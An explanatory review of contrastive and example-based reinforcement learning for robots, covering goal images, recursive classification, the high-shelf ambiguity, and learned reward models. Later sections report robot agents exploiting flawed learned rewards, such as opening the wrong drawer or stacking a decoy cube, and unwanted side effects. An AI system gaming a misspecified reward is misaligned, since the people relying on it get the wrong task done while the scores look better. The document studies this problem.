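Contrastive reinforcement learning was strongest on tasks in which the agent sees only a 64 × 64 pixel image and gets another image as its goal. On the two hardest, pushing a puck and moving a block between bins, it succeeded less than half the time, but none of the earlier goal-reaching methods made any progress. It also beat versions of the standard method with additions for learning from images. In a later experiment in the same paper, it succeeded 75% of the time on the pushing task with a fixed camera, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the earlier result. When the camera moved with the arm and the puck was out of view at first, it succeeded about 35% of the time.

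A small robustness test gave a more worrying result. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent to push an object on a white table, where it succeeded 78% of the time. Changing the object from black to red made little difference, but changing the table to yellow cut the success rate to 0%. They suggest this happened because the table takes up too much of the image. A person would consider the table's colour irrelevant to the task, but nothing in the training method teaches the agent to ignore it.

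The researchers also tested the method on AntMaze, a benchmark in which a four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze only from a fixed set of recordings. They added a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The method scored highest on five of the six mazes. On the two large ones, it scored 48.6 and 54.1, against 39.6 and 47.5 for implicit Q-learning (IQL), the strongest competitor. The method's lead on the two medium mazes was a point or two, within the margin of error, and IQL won on the simplest maze. IQL also doesn't relabel goals, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of contrastive learning from that of relabelling.

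In the paper's own online maze task for the ant, where the agent could practise, the goal was only the robot's horizontal position. Someone had chosen those two coordinates from a 111-dimensional state and decided that the position of the legs didn't matter. This was also the task on which a rival method that models the density of future states directly did best, probably because two numbers are easy to model.

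### Later work

Salakhutdinov co-wrote both papers and at least two follow-ups, *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) and *Inference via Interpolation* (2024). He did not work on the next four studies, but Eysenbach co-wrote three of them.

Most goal-reaching methods practise on a mixture of easy and hard goals. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave the agent the same hard goal in every attempt. On three tasks with a simulated arm, random movement never succeeded in 600,000 attempts. Contrastive reinforcement learning first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block to another bin and 15,895 at inserting a peg. It later did better with the single hard goal than with easier goals chosen by a person.

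It also beat soft actor-critic trained on Meta-World's shaped rewards, whose formulas include the 0.06 circle. The soft actor-critic agent's reward rose throughout training, yet it rarely reached the goal. This is some evidence for the complaint about shaping that the 2019 search paper made but did not measure, though it is not conclusive, since Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods had solved these tasks with shaped rewards.

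An agent given only a goal chooses its own method. In one training run on the block task, the arm learned to push the block against the wall of the bin and flick it across, while in another it learned to pick the block up and set it down gently. Both results match the goal image, so a person with a fragile block would need something other than that image to rule out the first method.

Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the agent explored so well before it had succeeded. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, trace this exploration to a second implied reward, the similarity between a visited state and the goal in the agent's learned representation. At first, almost every state is similar to the goal in this representation. As the agent visits states and doesn't find the goal there, training makes them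 less similar to it, so the agent moves on. Once an attempt succeeds, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent returns to them.

This result qualifies the formulas in the earlier papers, which describe what the agent maximises once its predictions are accurate. Early in training, what it maximises depends on the current state of its networks. According to Bastankhah and colleagues, the agent will head for a region that looks like the goal even if that region is far from the goal.

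Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that deepening the method's networks from the usual 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by 2 to 5 times on arm tasks and by more than 50 times on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Standard temporal-difference methods gained nothing beyond 4 layers. Behaviour often changed abruptly at a particular depth. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers, walked with 16, and learned to vault over a maze wall with 256. The extra depth takes a lot of computation, and it brought little benefit when the agent had to learn from fixed recordings.

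Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether goals are easier to specify than rewards. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, they combined contrastive learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm. Without any reward, their method matched or beat PPO with hand-written shaped rewards on 12 of 18 tasks. It did worse than PPO on continuous control, which includes most robot tasks.

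Osman and colleagues then took two games for teams of agents and wrote seven sensible-looking reward functions and seven goals for each. Performance varied far more between the best and worst reward than between the best and worst goal, and even coarse goals worked fairly well. This supports the case for goals, but the size of the gap depends on which rewards and goals they thought of. Both games also have discrete actions, where their method is strongest. They still had design work to do, because they had to choose how to represent the goals, for example whether to describe target positions or only which connections were complete.

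Other 2026 papers keep the same foundations. *PRTS* (2026) uses the implied reward of contrastive reinforcement learning unchanged, and *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) trains its policy on the encoders' inner product. Six years after C-learning, *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes that someone has supplied a rule for extracting the relevant coordinates from the state, such as the position of the robot or the object.

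*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a different problem, unobserved confounding, in which something missing from the recordings influenced both the actions and their results. Suppose a human operator pulled the door only when she could see that it was unbolted. If the recordings leave out the bolt, pulling appears to open the door every time, and an agent trained on them will also pull when the door is bolted. The paper argues that goal-conditioned reinforcement learning has no systematic way to handle this, and proposes a causal version of the contrastive method.

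## Specifying a task by examples of success, and what can still go wrong

An agent with a goal image tries to reach one particular state. This works when the task is to move a puck to one spot. But a person who wants an object cleared from a table doesn't care where it ends up, as long as it is off the table. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, the person instead provides a set of success examples, which can show many different successful outcomes.

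Success examples also differ from demonstrations, which record every step from start to finish and so need someone who can do the task. Eysenbach (2021) points out in *Recursive Classification*, a blog post about the method, that a person providing success examples can be quite bad at the task. They only have to pick out the few moments when they happened to succeed.

### Learning a reward first

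Earlier methods first trained a classifier to tell success examples from other states, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward. *SERL* (2024), a paper on a software package for training robots, describes a common version in which the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the task is done. A state rated 90% likely to be a success gets a reward of −0.11, and one rated 1% likely gets −4.6.

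The classifier can be unreliable on states it wasn't trained on, and the agent may reach such states as it searches for high reward. It may find one that the classifier labels a success but that looks nothing like success to a person. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) say in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that only examples of failure covering the entire state space could rule this out.

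Two partial remedies exist. A method called VICE labels every state the agent visits as a failure and retrains the classifier after each round, so a state wrongly classified as a success doesn't stay that way for long. Singh and colleagues add occasional queries to a person about whether an image shows success. They used this method to teach a real robot to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and slide a book onto a shelf, and their project page mentions 75 such queries.

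### Recursive classification

Eysenbach and colleagues drop the separate reward and train one classifier, C(s, a), to predict whether the agent will succeed in the future. The difficulty is that nobody has labelled the agent's experience. Their solution resembles C-learning, with success examples in place of observed future states. Training maximises

$$(1-\gamma)\log C(s^*,a^*) + \log\left(1-C(s,a)\right) + \gamma\,w\,\log C(s,a)$$

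The first term labels a success example, s\*, as 1. The example has no recorded action, so the current policy supplies a\*. The other two terms, much as in C-learning, label each recorded state-action pair both 0 and 1. The weight on the 1 label depends on w, the odds the classifier predicts at the next step.

If γ is 0.9 in the door example, and an open door stays open and always counts as success, the correct odds are 1 once the door is open, so C is 0.5. Because of how the method weights the labels, an output of 0.5 means certain success. The pull that opens the door gets a weight of 1 for the label 0 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the label 1, so the best output is 0.9/1.9, or 0.474. Turning the handle one step earlier gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the label 1, so the best output is 0.81/1.81, or 0.448. The odds of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 are the discounted chances of success, and the arm learns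 to turn the handle although no example shows it doing so.

The procedure converges when the states fit in a table and the data are fixed. As with C-learning, the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

### Seven tasks and three image tasks

The researchers tested the method on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. Five used a robot arm from Meta-World, and two used a robot hand, one to open a door and the other to hammer a nail. The method beat every earlier method they compared it with on all seven tasks. Those earlier methods made no progress on hammering or on moving an object between bins.

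Some of this lead may not come from recursive classification. The closest competitor, SQIL, gives a reward of 1 for success examples and 0 for everything else. Unlike the SQIL baseline, the new method also used predictions from ten steps ahead, which helped substantially on two of three tasks in a separate test. For the bin task, the researchers also changed how their method combines its two classifiers, because the predictions had been too small.

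The method needed one example for opening a drawer, 20 for pushing a puck and 100 for reaching. It also worked about equally well with any discount factor from 0.95 to 0.998, whereas C-learning's discount factor had to be tuned for each task.

In three further tasks the agent saw only images. Two involved reaching for an object, and in one of these the object's size changed at every attempt, so the agent could never reproduce an example exactly. It learned to reach for the object anyway, which would be difficult for a method that aims for one stored goal state. The third task was to clear an object off the table, and only the new method made progress on it.

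The paper reports that neither this method nor its competitors could learn image-based versions of the seven main tasks. The classifier's predictions are useful for choosing actions but too poorly calibrated to be read as the real chance of success. The method also failed when the examples came from all stages of expert demonstrations, presumably because it treated halfway states as finished ones. Whoever supplies the examples therefore needs to leave out unfinished states.

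### The high shelf and the low shelf

Even perfect examples of success don't fully specify what a robot should do. Suppose a person wants a robot to put boxes on shelves, and some attempts fail because the box falls off. The person succeeded in 20% of their attempts, and of the success examples, 80% show a high shelf and 20% a low one. These figures don't determine which shelf the robot should use.

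It depends on how often the person tried each one. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})\;p(\text{success})}{p_U(s)}$$

where p_U(s) is the share of the person's attempts that went to shelf s.

| Share of attempts (high, low) | Success on the high shelf | Success on the low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 20% |
| 20%, 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 80% | 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 5% |

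In the first case the shelves are equally good, and in the second the high one is sixteen times better. The examples are identical in both cases, so more of them wouldn't help.

Eysenbach and colleagues identify this ambiguity and show that any method based on success examples needs an assumption to resolve it. They assume that the person who provided the examples visited each state as often as it appears in the agent's own data, which amounts to assuming that the person and the agent have the same abilities. Earlier methods relied on the same assumption implicitly. It fits badly with one of the advantages the paper claims, that a person with two arms can make examples for a robot with one. Eysenbach and colleagues report that their method still succeeds in some cases that violate the assumption.

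They also derive a cautious alternative, in which the agent prepares for the worst possible p_U. If the robot always chooses the high shelf, the worst case is that nearly all of the person's attempts went there too. The many high-shelf examples then came from a great many tries, and the robot succeeds only 16% of the time. If it always chooses the low shelf, it succeeds only 4% of the time in the worst case. If it chooses the high shelf 80% of the time and the low shelf 20%, matching the examples, it succeeds at least 20% of the time, and no other division guarantees as much.

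In general, the worst-case success rate is

$$p(\text{success})\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}H^2\right)^2, \qquad H^2=\sum_s\left(\sqrt{\rho(s)}-\sqrt{q(s)}\right)^2$$

Here ρ(s) is the share of its time the agent spends in each state, q(s) is that state's share of the examples, and H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two distributions match. (The paper's statement of the result leaves out the outer square and the constant, but its proof includes them, and the best policy is the same either way.) So the cautious agent is matching the distribution of states it visits to that of the examples, as in state marginal matching. The mix of examples therefore affects what the agent learns to do. If someone photographed the high shelf more often because the light was better there, the robot would learn to prefer that shelf.

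The researchers argue that the ordinary method behaves somewhat like a cautious version if the agent keeps collecting data, and they didn't build a separate one. Frequent visits to a state make it common in the replay buffer, and its predicted success falls. In a small navigation task with two groups of success states, an agent trained on fixed data went straight to the nearer group, while one that kept collecting data visited both. The researchers acknowledge that the supporting theorem is weak, since it assumes that the agent can spend every step in a success state.

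### The reward that remains

For all its title, the paper proves that the method is equivalent to maximising a reward function:

$$r(s) = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

The method doesn't require anyone to know this probability, but a trained classifier is enough to recover it. Take the odds at the current step, minus γ times the odds at the next step. For the open door this gives 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and for the pull before it, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The researchers tried constraining this recovered reward during training and saw no benefit. The method removes the need to write a reward or to learn one in a separate stage.

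Eysenbach argues that this is still valuable, because examples could let people without programming skills teach a robot. Skipping the separate reward also removes the need to decide how often to update and regularise it, and leaves less code to get wrong.

The experiments support the second half of this argument better than the first, because no untrained person supplied any examples. The researchers generated the examples for the Meta-World tasks by setting positions in the simulator, and took those for the door and hammer tasks from the ends of recorded demonstrations.

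Learning a reward separately also remains common. *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, a follow-up by Hatch, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov, Levine and colleagues (2023), calls learning a reward function the typical approach to such problems. *PAKT* (2026) trains a success classifier for each of four robot assembly tasks and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85.

### States that only look successful

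Much recent work replaces the task-specific classifier with a general model that scores the robot's progress from footage. The person has to provide even less, often just a sentence, but the scores can be badly wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a test of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as asked.

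Training reinforces any behaviour that such mistakes reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut earned increasing reward from a vision-language model, which judges images against text, but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as rewards mainly in this way. When its own specialised model failed, the reward was more often too flat or noisy to learn from. A stricter threshold for success helps somewhat. *VLAW* (2026) substantially reduced false positives by counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

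Training with a learned reward can make an agent succeed more often while also making it do the wrong task more often, which is harder to notice than an agent that never succeeds. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's true measure of completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

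Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, slightly higher than the 0.61 it gave failures that opened the wrong drawer. The average over all attempts was 0.32. Most attempts failed without achieving much and scored low, so training replaced them with attempts that scored above average, whether they opened the right drawer or the wrong one. The usual check on a reward model is how often it ranks a random success above a random failure. That check would not have caught this problem, because Robometer did so 85% of the time, but it ranked a random success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

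The problem also occurred on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Luo and colleagues connect their result to earlier research on misspecified rewards, including Pan and colleagues (2022), who showed that more capable agents exploit such rewards more effectively.

Better models have not removed the problem. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. When comparing finished attempts, the best evaluators picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, against less than half by chance. Following an attempt as it happened was harder. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall score at telling gains in progress from losses,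 yet it caught only 36% of the losses. Objects put in the wrong place were especially hard to catch because the movement looks like progress. Liang and colleagues conclude that a model can be good enough for sorting recordings but not as a training reward, since training pushes an agent toward behavior that the model wrongly rewards.

None of these experiments used recursive classification, so we can only infer how far their results apply to it. Recursive classification has some protection that a fixed reward model lacks, because it keeps labelling the agent's own experience as 0, much as VICE does. But it also depends on generalising from the examples to new states. This is how the agent could reach for an object of a new size, but it might also lead the agent to treat the wrong drawer as the right one.

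### Side effects and means

Success examples, like goal images, leave the agent free to choose its method. For the table-clearing task, the researchers made the examples by deleting the object from the simulated scene, and they scored the agent on whether the object had left the visible area. An agent that pushed the object over the edge would match the examples and score as successful. This is harmless with a simulated puck but could break a vase. In principle, a scene with the object hidden from the camera would also match the examples. Liang and colleagues found that none of the evaluators they tested could report that the part of the scene needed to judge success was out of view.

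The drawer experiment offers a rough measure of side effects. Luo and colleagues also counted every attempt that pulled the upper drawer open by more than 2 centimetres, whether or not the robot opened the middle one. Subtracting the wrong-drawer failures leaves the attempts that opened the middle drawer but also disturbed the upper one. The share of these attempts rose by about 5 percentage points with Robometer and by about 3 with the true completion signal. The margins of error are too wide to rely on the exact figures, but some increase is to be expected, because a reward for opening the middle drawer, however accurate, gives the robot no reason to leave the upper one alone.

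Success examples might do better here, since they show the whole scene. If the upper drawer is shut in every example, a state with both drawers open matches them less well. However, the classifier would have to treat the upper drawer as relevant, and the examples don't mark it as such. A person could add pictures of bad outcomes, but in the one test of negative examples in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, labelling the starting state as a failure made no difference to hammering and made door opening worse. The paper did not test pictures of damage.

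Luo and colleagues found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures then stayed close to the level reached with true completion. The fix needs an instruction that names the relevant object. A folder of success pictures doesn't include one, so a person would have to supply it.

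### Examples that fit several intentions

Examples can also support different conclusions because they share a feature the person never thought about. In the drawer examples for recursive classification, the researchers placed the gripper on the handle every time. Those pictures fit "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is open and the gripper is on the handle" equally well. The implied reward is zero for any state that never occurs among the examples, so an open drawer with the arm folded away would earn a reward only if the network happened to generalise to it. The researchers measured only how far the drawer opened, so their results can't distinguish between the two readings. The difference hardly matters for this task, but it would matter for a robot that should let go of a hot pan.

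Details of the scene can determine whether a shared feature causes trouble. In a second experiment by Luo and colleagues, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy of nearly the same colour. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took a cube from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube was there. When the decoy was in the favoured position, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes swapped places, training lowered that share from 18% to 0%, and the robot appeared to have learned what the person wanted.
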